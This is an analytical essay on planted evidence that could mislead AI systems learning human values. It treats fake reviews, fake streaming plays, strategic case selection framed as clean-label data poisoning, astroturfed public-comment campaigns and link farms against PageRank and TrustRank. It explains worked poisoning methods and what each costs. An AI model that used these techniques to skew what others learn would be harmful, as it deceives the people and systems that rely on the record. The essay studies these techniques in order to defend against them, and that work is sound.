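These reviews could all be accurate about the product, since the company's machine is quiet and its rivals' machines may be noisy. They misrepresent only how much the reviewers cared about noise, so a platform that checked only the factual claims would find nothing wrong. The company could get a similar result without inventing anything, by asking for reviews only from customers who had thanked it for a good night's sleep.

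A learner that accepts the result will mislead people beyond the company's own customers. If it advises other manufacturers on what to build, they may all make machines that are a little quieter and harder to clean.

### Machine-written reviews and the law

The main sample of products in the study by He and colleagues dates from 2019 and 2020, before language models could produce a convincing review on demand. Sellers then paid real people partly because Amazon's software was more likely to catch reviews by bots or by low-paid workers with poor English. A language model removes this disadvantage, and it can write a thousand reviews that each stress quietness in different words. It doesn't remove the cost of the purchase, which made up most of the price of a fake Amazon review. Machine-written reviews should therefore make the biggest difference on sites where anyone can post, because writing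 was the main expense there.

In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission brought its first case over paid fake reviews, against a company that sold a weight-loss supplement on Amazon. A commission rule in force since October 2024 bans businesses from creating, selling or buying fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, and allows fines for knowing violations. In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned fake reviews since April 2025 and requires sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against them. The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces the act, can fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover. The authority began investigating fake reviews in 2020, and in 2025 Google and Amazon promised it that they would do more to detect them.

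The British approach looks more promising for a learner because it puts pressure on the few companies that hold the reviews. Regulators will struggle to trace sellers who recruit in private groups, which, as He and colleagues observed, reappear soon after Facebook deletes them. Both laws protect shoppers, though, so it would be hard to prosecute anyone for a review that is honest about the product but written to influence what an AI system infers about buyers, unless somebody had paid for it or invented the reviewer.

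### Is behaviour harder to fake than words?

Smith's case suggests that a fake play costs roughly 0.03 cents. According to the indictment, he spent more than $1.3 million on the debit cards that paid for his accounts, mostly between 2020 and 2023. In February 2024 he boasted that his music had generated over 4 billion plays since 2019. The periods don't match exactly, and the estimate leaves out his computers, his helpers and the songs, but even several times as much would be far below a cent. By his own account, each play earned about 0.3 cents.

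The table compares this with the other kinds of evidence. The last two rows use the invented figures for the humidifier.

| False evidence | What the faker pays for | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Click on an open web page | Software and an internet connection | Less than a play, as it needs no subscription |
| Play on a streaming service | A share of a subscription | 0.03 cents |
| Review on a site open to anyone | Writing, and an account | A few minutes' work, or almost nothing with a language model |
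| Purchase of one's own product | The product and the platform's fee | $15 |
| Five-star review with a verified purchase | The same, plus payment fee, tax and sometimes a commission | $18 to $24 |

Behaviour is therefore not always harder to fake than words. Clicks and plays are among the cheapest things to fake, while a verified review, though made of words, is the most expensive item in the table because it comes with a purchase. A false purchase costs the seller less than half of what it costs an ordinary customer, since most of the money returns to the seller.

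Fickinger and colleagues' result that people stay honest when demonstrations require a sacrifice depends on each lie requiring one. A streaming subscriber pays the same whether she plays ten songs a month or ten thousand, so Smith's costs rose with the number of his accounts, not the number of his plays. Charging for each play would have made his scheme unprofitable, because only part of what listeners pay comes back as royalties, but it would also have put off most of the service's real customers.

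A fake play costs far less than a fake review, but it also has much less influence. The products in He and colleagues' study had a median of 45 reviews when they first appeared in the Facebook groups. Buying 45 fake reviews at $18 each would cost $810. Matching Taylor Swift's 9.3 million plays would cost about $3,000 in subscriptions. Both are small amounts for a company, but the $810 would influence how good one humidifier appears to be, while the $3,000 would influence what a large audience appears to like.

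Fakers also risk legal penalties. Smith lost his profits and his freedom, but his scheme had run for about seven years, and his was the first US criminal case for streaming fraud. Fakers have less to fear if they live abroad, or if they want influence and collect no royalties that investigators could trace.

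## Court cases chosen to shape the law that is learned

A court ruling is harder to fake than a play or a review, because somebody has to bring a real dispute, the other side can attack the evidence, and the judge usually gives reasons in public. This makes law an attractive source for an AI system that has to learn what a society values. But an interested party can still distort the record by influencing which disputes reach a judge. The record as a whole can then be misleading even if every ruling in it is genuine and correct.

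### The case for learning values from law

*Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023) proposes that AI systems should take democratically made law as their main guide to society's values. Besides obeying the law, a system would treat it as a record of what people were trying to achieve, and work out from it how to act in situations that no legislator foresaw. Lawyers already do something similar, because nobody can write a contract or a statute that covers every circumstance. A statute might require drivers to take reasonable care, and court rulings then show what that means on an icy road or outside a school.

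The main alternative to learning values from law is to teach AI systems ethics directly. Nay objects that philosophers have no agreed theory and no accepted way of choosing one, and that surveys of moral opinion soon go out of date and carry no authority. Courts settle disputes about what the law means, and legislatures revise it as opinions change. People who dislike the result can complain to their elected representatives, which they can't do if a company picks the ethics. Nay also argues that companies are more likely to adopt an AI system that understands the law than one that is more moral but less profitable, because they want to avoid fines and their managers want to avoid prison.

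Nay accepts that law partly reflects who has held political power and that it does not address many things people care about, but he still considers it the most legitimate source available. That claim is reasonable for statutes, which elected legislators pass. It is weaker for case law, the body of past rulings, because judges can rule only on the disputes people bring to them. In common-law countries such as the US, higher courts' rulings also bind lower courts as precedents, so which disputes people bring affects the law itself.

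### What the legal record leaves out

Developers already train on a lot of legal text. According to *Law as a Lamppost* (Freilich, 2025), patents are the largest component of C4, a Google dataset used to train many language models, and court opinions are a significant part of The Pile, another dataset. Developers use such text because it is free, plentiful and well organised, although nobody designed it to represent the population.

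Freilich shows that rules with no obvious connection to information affect what the public record contains. In the US, property sales are public but leases usually are not, so researchers know a lot about foreclosures and much less about evictions. Federal court records are easier to get than state ones, so a rule about which court hears a dispute also affects whether anyone studies it. One algorithm used in child welfare decisions took account of parents' mental health treatment, but the government knew only about treatment the state had paid for, so the algorithm was partly measuring income.

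Settlements leave another gap. *Legal Tech and the Litigation Playing Field* (Engstrom, 2023) reports that about half of US personal injury claims by claimants with lawyers end before anyone files a lawsuit. Many filed lawsuits end in a voluntary dismissal, which doesn't disclose any settlement amount.

The disputes that go to trial are not a random sample of all disputes, even when nobody is trying to influence the law. Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, explain why, using a model that George Priest and Benjamin Klein published in 1984. Suppose an injured worker claims $100,000 from her employer, a trial would cost each side $10,000, and settling costs nothing. If she thinks she has a 50% chance of winning, a trial is worth $40,000 to her, and she will settle for anything above that. If the company puts her chance at 16%, it expects a trial to cost it $26,000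 and won't offer more, so the two sides can't agree and a judge decides the case.

In the model, those percentages come from a modest disagreement about the facts of a close case. If the company were obviously at fault, the same disagreement would leave the two sides only about two percentage points apart. The worker might put her chance of winning at 99.9% and the company might put it at 97.8%. She would then want at least $89,900 and the company would pay up to $107,800, so they would settle. Trials therefore tend to concern hard cases, and a learner that uses only judgments will overestimate how contested the law is.

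Klerman and Lee report that nearly all litigation models and a large body of evidence support the basic claim that tried cases are unrepresentative. Priest and Klein's more famous prediction, that under certain conditions plaintiffs will win about half of trials, has only modest support.

### Settling the cases that would set a bad precedent

A company that repeatedly faces the same kind of claim has a further reason to care which cases go to trial. Galanter (1974), in *Why the Haves Come Out Ahead*, calls such a party a repeat player, in contrast to a "one-shotter" such as a person injured in a single accident. Galanter points out that some outcomes affect whole classes of later cases, so a repeat player can settle where it expects an unfavourable rule and go to court where it expects a favourable one. He expects precedents over time to be "relatively skewed toward those favorable to" repeat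 players (quoted in Engstrom).

Suppose losing to the injured worker would cost the company three times the damages, because other workers could rely on the ruling. The most the company will pay to settle rises from $26,000 to $58,000. The worker will accept anything above $40,000, so they now settle and no judge rules. Suppose a second worker has a much weaker claim. She thinks her chance of winning is 40%, while the company thinks it is 1%. She wants at least $30,000, and the company won't pay more than $13,000, even allowing for the precedent. That case goes to trial, and the company will probably win it.

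The first worker is sensible to settle, because she gets more than she expected from a trial. But the settlements harm later workers, who have no favourable ruling to cite, and anyone who studies the record. Like a censor's deletions, they leave a record that is genuine but skewed. If judges would side with the worker in 60 of 100 such disputes and the company settles 50 of those 60, workers will win only 10 of the 50 remaining judgments, or 20%.

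The evidence for this is fairly good, although it mostly concerns who wins rather than what a learner would conclude. Klerman and Lee report partial support for the prediction that the side with more at stake wins more often at trial. *The Two Motifs of Why the Haves Come Out Ahead* describes a large body of research that confirms the success of repeat players. But much of that research compares organisations with individuals, and organisations also tend to have more money and better lawyers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of choosing cases.

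Software may make it easier to choose which cases go to judgment. Engstrom describes tools that Walmart developed with a law firm and a technology company for employment disputes and falls in shops. They reportedly predict how a case will end and what it will cost to fight, partly from the identity of the plaintiff's lawyer. A company with such tools can settle strong claims quickly and take weak ones to judgment, which Engstrom calls the "litigation of losers". This could also reduce damages. In many states, judges decide whether an award is reasonable by comparing it with past awards, and awards won with weak claims would lower that benchmark.

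Engstrom thinks this is almost certainly already skewing the law, but supports the claim more with a plausible mechanism than with measurements. Plaintiffs' success rate in federal civil judgments fell from 70% in 1985 to 40% or less in recent decades. Engstrom lists many possible causes, including changes in the types of cases, the judges and the statutes. An AI system that interpreted the decline as the public turning against people who sue could easily be wrong.

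### Paying people not to settle

Avraham and Rosen-Zvi (2025), in *The Problem of Biased Precedents*, propose two kinds of insurance to bring the missing cases back into court. Both rely on a third party that cares about the precedent, such as a charity, an interest group or a government body.

Suppose the company offers the first worker $50,000. Under settlement insurance, a campaign group could promise her at least that much if she refuses the offer and goes to trial. She then risks little except her time. If she has a 50% chance of winning and would get nothing from the court if she lost, the promise costs the group $25,000 on average. Judgment insurance is similar, but it guarantees the amount she could expect from a court, so it doesn't depend on an offer. She pays no premium, because the insurer is paying for a precedent.

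This would add the sort of ruling that repeat players keep out of the record. But the insurer is an interested party too, and will prefer claims likely to set the precedent it wants. Both sides would then be choosing their cases, which is probably better than a record that only one side has shaped. The arrangement wouldn't help people who suffer from a bad precedent but have no wealthy sympathisers.

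### A learner that follows the nearest precedent

*A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation* (Dutz, Shao and colleagues, 2026) models how much someone can change the law by choosing cases. In the model, a high court decides every case by a fixed standard. A lower court doesn't know the standard and learns a rule from the high court's past rulings. A strategic litigator knows the standard and how the lower court learns. She can't change the high court's decisions, but she can choose which cases it hears. Her goal is to bring the lower court's rule as close as possible to the one she prefers.

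In the simplest version, each case is a point on a line, and the lower court decides a new case the same way as the nearest precedent. Suppose the line measures how careless an employer was, from 0 (took every precaution) to 1 (took none), and the high court holds employers liable from 0.5 upwards. So far it has ruled against a worker at 0.2 and for a worker at 0.8. The lower court's boundary is therefore halfway between them, at 0.5, which happens to match the high court's.

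An employer now lets a claim at 0.4 go to judgment, and the high court correctly rules against the worker. The boundary moves to the midpoint between 0.4 and 0.8, which is 0.6. Workers with claims between 0.5 and 0.6 will lose in the lower court, although the high court would have ruled for them. If a worker's lawyer then wins a case at 0.6, also correctly, the boundary returns to 0.5.

Nobody in this example made a false statement. Dutz and colleagues compare the method to "clean-label" data poisoning, in which an attacker adds correctly labelled examples to a model's training data so that it gets some other example wrong. A larger record of rulings would not necessarily protect against this. With 10,000 earlier rulings, all below 0.2 or above 0.8, the single case at 0.4 would have moved the boundary just as far.

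The damage is limited, though, because the high court's standard must lie between the nearest loss and the nearest win. The lower court's rule therefore can't be wrong by more than half the distance between them. That maximum was 0.3 at the start, 0.2 after the employer's case and 0.1 after the worker's. The employer's case thus increased the rule's actual error while reducing its maximum possible error.

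### Why it can pay to lose

Dutz and colleagues observe that in this version, a litigator can gain by bringing a case she is sure to lose. Suppose there are no precedents, and the lower court rules for every plaintiff until it has a precedent to follow. A litigator wants plaintiffs to lose 95% of cases and win the other 5%, and the high court disagrees with her about every case. If she brings a case from the 5%, the high court rules against the plaintiff she wanted to win. With that loss as its only precedent, the lower court then rules against every plaintiff, so it agrees with her in 95% of cases instead of 5%.

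They also show that choosing the most helpful case at each step can permanently harm the litigator's own aims. Suppose she wants plaintiffs to win at 0.6 or above, but the high court rules for them only at 0.8 or above. There are again no precedents, so any loss brings the lower court closer to what she wants by making it reject every claim. But if she picks a loss at 0.5, the best she can do afterwards is add a win at 0.8, which leaves the boundary at 0.65, and it can never go lower. If she had picked a loss at 0.4 instead, a win at 0.8 would have put the boundary at exactly 0.6.

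Planning two cases at a time isn't always enough either. If she wants plaintiffs to win in the lowest and highest thirds of the line and lose in the middle, and the high court agrees with her, no pair of cases gives her a better result than a lower court that rules for every plaintiff. Three cases produce exactly the rule she wants, with a win at 1/6, a loss at 1/2 and a win at 5/6. Every available case may make things worse for her by itself, even though several together would give her everything she wants.

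A campaign would therefore be hard to detect by checking whether a party won each case, or whether each case helped it. These results also imply an advantage for repeat players, since a one-shotter has no second or third case to plan. Dutz and colleagues give an efficient method for choosing the best set of cases from a list of available disputes.

The analysis then extends to cases with several features, such as the severity of an injury and the employer's carelessness. The lower court draws the straight boundary that leaves the widest possible margin between wins and losses. The litigator can achieve her preferred rule only if it points in broadly the same direction as the high court's standard and existing precedents don't prevent it. If the rule is achievable and she can bring any facts she likes, two cases are enough to produce it exactly. With real disputes she has less choice, because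 she can't litigate a hypothetical case.

Dutz and colleagues warn that the results of such a simple model may not apply to real US courts. Real litigators don't know for certain how judges will rule, and judges are not perfectly consistent. Only one litigator is active in the model. Perhaps most importantly, its high court gives no reasons for its rulings. If the judge in the case at 0.4 had explained that employers are liable from 0.5 upwards, the lower court would have had no reason to move its boundary.

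### What a model trained on case law might learn

A language model is trained on the reasons for rulings as well as the results, along with dissents, statutes and commentary. This should make it less vulnerable than the lower court to a single well-placed case, but it may be more vulnerable to an imbalance in the number of rulings on each side. If most published opinions about workplace injuries explain why the employer was not to blame, the model will have been trained on that argument much more often than on its opposite.

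Precedent can make the imbalance worse. Once the boundary has moved to 0.6, lower courts will reject every claim between 0.5 and 0.6. A learner might count 200 such rulings as 200 separate signs that society doesn't blame these employers, although they all follow from one case that an employer chose. If lawyers then use software trained on those rulings to decide which clients to accept, fewer of these workers will sue, and there will be fewer chances to correct the mistake.

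This is still a prediction, because Dutz and colleagues prove results about simple learning rules and don't test a language model, and the legal scholarship concerns precedents and damages. A model could also learn from other sources that most claims settle, and adjust for the missing cases.

### Do opponents correct the bias?

Defenders of the courts can reply that litigation has a built-in remedy, because if one side brings a case at 0.4, the other can bring one at 0.6. This can work very well when both sides are well organised. An employer would like a claim to lose as close to the standard as possible, perhaps at 0.49, and a union would like one to win at 0.51. If both succeed, the boundary ends up at exactly 0.5, which might not have happened with a random selection of cases.

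Repeat players sometimes sue each other. *Do the Haves Still Come Out Ahead* notes that they may need a court's ruling when they disagree about a matter of principle, and that publicity can make it hard for governments to settle highly visible cases. But repeat players who want to keep dealing with each other tend to avoid suing, and mediation or a settlement may suit them better.

The remedy is weakest when a repeat player faces a series of one-shotters. Challenging the facts of the case at 0.4 doesn't help if they are true, so somebody has to win a case nearer the standard, and the employer can pay each worker with such a case to settle. A worker's lawyer is supposed to serve her interests, not those of future claimants, and often can't afford a trial. Engstrom notes that the median jury award in a US car accident case was $17,000 in 2005, which would earn the lawyer about $5,500. Future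 claimants are no more likely to pay for a better precedent, because they are one of Olson's large groups.

Opponents may also lack the right case. If the best one available is at 0.7, winning it brings the boundary back only to 0.55. Some interests go unrepresented because the law gives nobody the right to sue on their behalf. Even perfect competition between litigants would lead the learner only to the high court's standard, which may differ from what the public values.

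### Brown v. Board of Education

Choosing cases strategically can also serve justice. In Brown v. Board of Education (1954), the US Supreme Court ruled that racial segregation in public schools was unconstitutional. Dutz and colleagues cite it as a famous example of strategic litigation, because the lawyers designed a case about schools to undermine the doctrine of "separate but equal" much more broadly.

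Brown challenged an existing doctrine rather than filling a gap between precedents, as the employer's case did. Dutz and colleagues extend their model to cover such challenges. In the extended model, the high court's views have changed, but it discards old rulings only when a new one can't be reconciled with them, and then as few as possible. A litigator who wants to remove an old precedent has to bring cases that force such a conflict. With straight boundaries, she needs at most 2d + 1 cases to get an achievable rule, where d is the number of features, so 21 are enough for ten features.

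A learner that threw out every strategically chosen case would lose Brown and keep the older rulings that allowed segregation. Those rulings were poor evidence of what Americans as a whole valued, because many Black citizens in the segregated states could not vote for the people who made the laws. A learner also can't reliably separate advocacy from manipulation by checking whether someone added a ruling to the record or kept one out. A company that buys off strong claims keeps rulings out, but the employer with the claim at 0.4 added one, as the lawyers in Brown did.

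## Fake public comments and astroturfing

Before making a rule, a government agency often asks the public for comments and keeps them in a file called a docket. A docket looks like a direct record of what citizens want, and adding to it costs far less than bringing a court case. This makes it a natural target for astroturfing, or making a campaign by a few sponsors look like spontaneous support from many people. The name plays on "grassroots" and AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass. A letter-writing campaign is astroturfing if its organizers hide who is behind the letters or sign them with the names of people who never agreed. Openly asking a group's members to write in is ordinary politics, even if they all send the same letter.

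### How public comments work

Most US federal agencies have to publish a proposed rule, let anyone comment on it, and respond to the comments when they issue the final version. An agency must consider every relevant point but doesn't have to change the rule in response, according to *Tax Regulations* (2026), a report by GAO, the office that audits the government for Congress. People can comment on regulations.gov, which accepts anonymous comments.

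Few proposed rules attract many comments. GAO picked ten proposed tax rules at random and found that one had 11,050 comments, but half had 11 or fewer. A few dozen planted comments would make up most of a docket that small.

### The net-neutrality docket

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net-neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million comments, a record. New York's Attorney General concluded that nearly 18 million of them were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

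About 8.5 million of the fakes came from a campaign for repeal funded by the broadband industry. According to Common Dreams' *New York AG Reveals Telecom Giants Funded Secret Campaign* (2021), the campaign, run through a non-profit whose members include AT&T and Comcast, cost $4.2 million, which works out to about 50 cents per fake comment. The industry hired lead generators, companies that collect people's details for marketers, to recruit supporters with gift cards and prize draws. Nearly all of these companies made up the responses instead.

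The investigation found no evidence that the broadband companies directly knew of the fraud (Today's General Counsel, *AG Report*, 2021). A sponsor can thus pay for real supporters and get invented ones, because a contractor has its own reason to fabricate supporters when its client wants a large number of them.

The other side also submitted fake comments. One college student in California submitted about 7.7 million, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*, nearly as many as the whole industry campaign.

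That left about 4 million genuine comments. Suppose that all the fakes from outside the industry campaign, some 9.5 million, opposed repeal. A simple count would then have shown 39% in favour of repeal if every genuine commenter had opposed it, and 57% if every one had supported it. A learner that counted comments would have found a fairly even split whatever the genuine commenters thought.

### Letters to Southern California's air regulator

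In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, rejected rules to encourage a switch from gas heaters to electric ones. The district usually gets a handful of comments on an agenda item, but it got more than 20,000 opposing these rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026). The comments came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for campaigns. The consultant who ran the campaign is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the local gas utility, which opposed the rules. He did not answer when the newspaper asked who had paid for the campaign.

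The agency's staff grew suspicious. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that several messages came from the same CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. One thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that the agency had written. Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two had sent a letter and three knew nothing about the letters sent in their names.

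The agency rightly called this inconclusive. Even if those five people had been a random sample, the true share of unauthorised letters could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They probably weren't a random sample, since someone whose name has been misused may be more likely to reply. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, suggested that the three had forgotten. *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), an opinion piece in the same newspaper, the Los Angeles Times, calls the whole flood fake, which the evidence doesn't establish.

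Clevinger also denied that AI had written the letters, though he said other campaigns were using the company's AI writing tool. For an AI system learning human values from the letters, whether the people named had agreed to them matters more than who or what drafted them.

The letters would be a poor guide to local opinion even if everyone named on them had agreed to send them. Clevinger said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its "database of advocates", so at most about 4% of them wrote. The consultant said CiviClick knew which local people would respond to the message. Such a campaign has little reason to invite letters from people who like the rules. A learner could check every signature and still miss this selection.

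The board rejected the rules 7 to 5. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the letters had almost certainly influenced the decision, but the board was also under other pressure. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, an earlier version of the same story, mentions that a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge in court any ban or penalty on gas appliances.

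### Sign-ins against a Washington State tax

Washington State lets people register for or against a bill on the legislature's website before a hearing. According to KVI, a Seattle radio station, they enter their details and tick a box to say they are not a bot, and the system doesn't otherwise verify who they are. In February 2026, a bill for an income tax on millionaires drew more than 100,000 sign-ins against it, the most for any bill in the state's history.

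Invest in Washington Now, a group that supports the tax, alleged fraud. It counted more than 22,000 duplicate names for one hearing, but accepted that some might belong to different people with common names. GeekWire's *Group alleges fake sign-ins used to pad apparent opposition* reports that one of the bill's sponsors, Senator Victoria Hunt, found that somebody had registered her as an opponent. Wilson (2026), in *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments*, adds that the list of opponents included dozens of leaders of unions that backed the tax. He describes the campaign as apparently the first to use an AI-backed system, though a simple script would work just as well because sign-ins don't require a written comment.

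Republican senators replied in the Washington Senate Republican Caucus' *Income tax sets another state record for most unpopular bill* that the opposition was real and that the website has safeguards against bots. Unmitigated Risk's blog post *The Data Doesn't Support the Narrative* gives them some support. It found suspicious names that appeared only overnight, about 3% of the opponents and 8% of the supporters. Without them, opponents still outnumbered supporters 90,408 to 9,112. This check would miss any fakes entered during the day. But even if every duplicate that Invest in Washington Now counted was a fake opponent, roughly three quarters of the opponents would remain.

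So fraud probably doesn't explain most of the margin. But the margin doesn't show that 91% of the state opposed the tax either. Invest in Washington Now says that several polls found over 60% support. KUOW's *Supporters claim fraudulent sign-ins made Washington's proposed millionaire's tax look unpopular* also reports that polling has shown the tax could be popular, although voters have rejected income and corporate taxes ten times in the past century. Republicans had asked their followers to sign in, and many evidently did. KUOW describes sign-ins as a better guide to how well interest groups organise than to public opinion.

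The legislature passed the tax anyway. The Washington Senate Republican Caucus' *That’s a wrap! Session ends with a whimper* still cites the sign-ins as proof that the tax bill was the most unpopular in state history. An AI system trained on that page could pick up the same conclusion without ever seeing the sign-ins.

### When the letters stop matching

Agencies used to spot mass campaigns by the wording their letters shared, and small variations did not hide it very well. A template with ten gaps and three possible phrases for each can produce 59,049 different letters, but any two of them will, on average, have the same phrase in about a third of the gaps. People writing independently would share far fewer phrases, so software that compares short runs of words can group the campaign's letters together.

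A language model can write each letter from scratch, with a different structure and different personal details. Officials at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, told GAO that this had already increased their work. A rule they proposed in 2023 on digital assets such as cryptocurrency has 44,821 comments on regulations.gov, and GAO confirmed that some commenters reported using AI. Other commenters complained that people were "spamming" the agency with machine-written comments that would drown out their own.

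The IRS's software for finding near-duplicate comments helped with this rule, but the agency has used it on only about five rules. The agency cannot identify text that AI helped to write. Its officials also believe they have to consider every unique comment, whether or not AI wrote it, so a campaign that once gave them one letter to answer could now give them thousands.

GAO did not find that these comments were fake. A comment is still genuine if a taxpayer uses a chatbot to write up an objection she holds, and she might otherwise have stayed silent. The officials said the volume of comments hadn't substantially delayed the rule.

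When the comments in a campaign are worded differently, agencies have to rely more on how they arrive. South Coast's staff examined metadata as well as language patterns, according to Planning Magazine, and the blogger in Washington looked at the time of day comments arrived. A learner that has only the published text of a docket doesn't have sending addresses or server logs, so it is less likely than the agency to recognise a campaign.

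### Do the numbers matter?

There is a good argument that fake comments do little harm, because a rulemaking is not a vote. An accountant who points out that brokers don't have the information a new tax form asks for can change the rule, but ten thousand people who write only that they dislike the tax give the agency nothing new to consider. IRS officials similarly told GAO that their legal obligations are the same however many comments arrive. If 20,000 fake letters all make the same sound point, the agency ought to consider it even though the letters are fake, and needs to answer it only once.

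This describes federal agencies' legal obligations better than it describes how officials behave. South Coast's board includes elected politicians, and KUOW reports that some Washington lawmakers consider sign-ins. The New York investigation concluded that many of the comments had given the FCC "cover" for its repeal, so comment counts may help officials justify a decision even if the counts don't determine it. Fake comments can also lead officials to ignore real people. A Sierra Club campaigner told Planning Magazine that the more AI comments arrive, the less credible all comments will become.

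### An AI system that reads for reasons

An AI system could also collect the reasons given in a docket's comments and ignore how often each one appears. GAO did something similar when it used a large language model to summarise the public's suggestions for new tax rules and guidance, which resulted in a list of five concerns, including affordable housing and the taxation of digital assets.

A system like this would have some protection against repeated arguments, since an argument is equally sound whoever makes it, but much less against false testimony. The regulator can check a landlord's claim that a new heater will cost $3,000 by asking an installer. But nobody else can check a pensioner's statement that she would rather put up with dirtier air than pay another $50 for a water heater, and if she doesn't exist, her letter is worthless. Much of what people write about their values is testimony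 of this kind.

Machine-written text also makes it easy to produce many different reasons for a position. If the AI system gives every distinct reason the same weight, an interested party will submit forty weaker arguments instead of repeating its best one.

It is also hard to ignore completely how often a point is made. A summary has to leave something out, and the obvious way to choose is to keep the most frequent points. The IRS received between 51 and 105 suggestions for each of its annual plans, so a few dozen generated letters might have been enough to add a sixth concern to GAO's list. Repetition is even harder to discount when a model is trained on a docket, because models memorise repeated text better.

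Suppose a system managed to reduce a docket on gas heaters to a list of the honest reasons in it, and found two, that cleaner air would help children with asthma and that new heaters are expensive. The list would be the same whether 900 of every 1,000 residents cared more about the air or 900 cared more about the cost. One correct comment is enough to establish a fact, such as the price of a heater, but what a community values depends partly on how many people are on each side, which the list leaves out.

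The learner could instead use the docket to learn people's reasons and a survey of randomly chosen residents to estimate how many support each side. A thousand replies would give each side's share to within about three percentage points, and a sponsor couldn't add names to the sample. But at the response rate South Coast got, a thousand replies would take more than 34,000 invitations, and the people who replied might not be typical.

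### Proposed remedies

Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, introduced the main proposal in the US Congress, the *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (H.R. 9643, 2026). It would require federal agencies to verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human submitted each electronic comment. Agencies would also have to label mass comments, which the bill defines as large, organised submissions of identical or "substantively identical" comments under different names.

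The labels would have to be machine-readable, so a learner could recognise a campaign and decide how much weight to give it. The original bill also allowed an agency to publish one sample of a mass comment, marked with the number of copies received. A learner would then have had the letter's reasoning and the count without reading thousands of copies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026), which the committee's chairman offered in July, leaves out both the sample and the count.

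The human check would make it harder for one person to submit millions of comments with software. It wouldn't stop someone from pasting in a machine-written letter, or from typing another person's name, since the bill doesn't require agencies to confirm that the name belongs to the sender. Proof that each comment comes from a distinct real person would help prevent impersonation, but some commenters might lose their anonymity.

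The House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026) announced on 22 July that the committee had approved the bill. According to Legis1, the vote was 24 to 19, with Republicans in favour and Democrats against. In mid-August, LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) listed no further action.

GAO recommended that the IRS adopt procedures for mass comments, including those written with AI. The Treasury disagreed and said its existing guidelines are deliberately non-prescriptive. GAO replied that the IRS manual contains no specific guidance on the subject.

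A 2019 California law requires automated accounts to disclose that they are bots when they try to influence people on political or commercial matters, but it doesn't mention AI. CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports that state lawmakers asked the Attorney General to investigate the South Coast letters. The South Coast agency is considering a secure portal for comments. The House bill covers only federal agencies, so it would not have applied to those letters or the sign-ins in Washington State.

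## What search-engine optimisation teaches

Search engines have faced planted evidence since the 1990s, long before government agencies had to cope with floods of machine-written comments. A search engine estimates which pages people will find useful, and anyone who sells something online gains if it picks their pages. Usefulness is much narrower than human values, but web search is the longest-running case of a system learning from sources that have a reason to mislead it.

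### Links as votes

Google's founders estimated a page's importance from the links to it. Their method, PageRank, was meant to measure the human interest and attention that pages receive, as *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998) puts it. A link counts as a vote, and votes from high-scoring pages count for more. A page that links to several others divides its vote equally among them. In a slightly rescaled form:

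score = 0.15 + 0.85 × the sum of (score ÷ number of outgoing links) over all the pages that link to it

Every page gets 0.15 just for existing. A computer repeats the calculation for all pages until the scores settle.

Suppose ten blogs each link only to a town's newspaper, and nobody links to the blogs. Each blog scores 0.15, so the newspaper scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 10 × 0.15, or about 1.43. The newspaper links to the library and to a residents' page about traffic, which each score 0.76. The delivery company also has a page about traffic, but nobody links to it, so it scores 0.15.

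The company now creates five bogus pages that link only to its own page, raising that page's score to 0.79, just above the residents' page. If the company's page also links back to all five, the score it passes to them returns to it, and its score settles at 2.84, almost twice the newspaper's. This arrangement is called a link farm, and Zhou and Pei (2009) describe such artificial link structures as the most common way of boosting a page's rank. The farm works because each new page adds another 0.15, whether or not anyone reads it.

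### Starting from pages that a person has checked

*Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) proposes a method that removes the baseline score PageRank gives every page. It relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. The method first runs PageRank with the links reversed, to find sites from which many others can be reached, and a human expert checks the top-ranked sites. The approved sites share all the initial trust equally, and every other site starts with none. Trust then spreads along links as in PageRank, divided among each page's outgoing links and reduced by 15% at each step.

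If the newspaper is the only seed and its trust is set at 1, the residents' page gets 0.85 ÷ 2, or about 0.43. The delivery company gets nothing, and a million more bogus pages wouldn't help it. But if the company slips one link into the newspaper's comment section, the newspaper's trust divides three ways and the company receives 0.28. Its farm then recycles that trust until the company has slightly more than the newspaper.

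| Page | PageRank before the farm | PageRank with the farm | Trust with the farm | Trust after one planted link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1 | 1 |
| Residents' page | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Delivery company | 0.15 | 2.84 | 0 | 1.02 |
| Each blog | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

Gyöngyi and colleagues knew about planted links on message boards. They also describe the "honey pot", a site that attracts links from good sites by offering something useful, such as copies of software manuals, but also contains hidden links to spam.

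Gyöngyi and his colleagues tested TrustRank on 31 million sites from the search engine AltaVista. Spam sites were common at the top of their first list of candidate seeds, because spammers had copied an entire web directory with all its links. After removing sites that no major directory listed, Gyöngyi examined 1,250 of the rest and approved 178 as seeds.

The researchers sorted the sites into 20 groups by PageRank, then into groups of the same sizes by TrustRank. In a sample that Gyöngyi had also judged by hand, almost 20% of the sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam, while the top five TrustRank groups contained virtually none. However, 31% of the sites in the eleventh TrustRank group were spam. The researchers acknowledge that having one of themselves judge the sites could bias the results.

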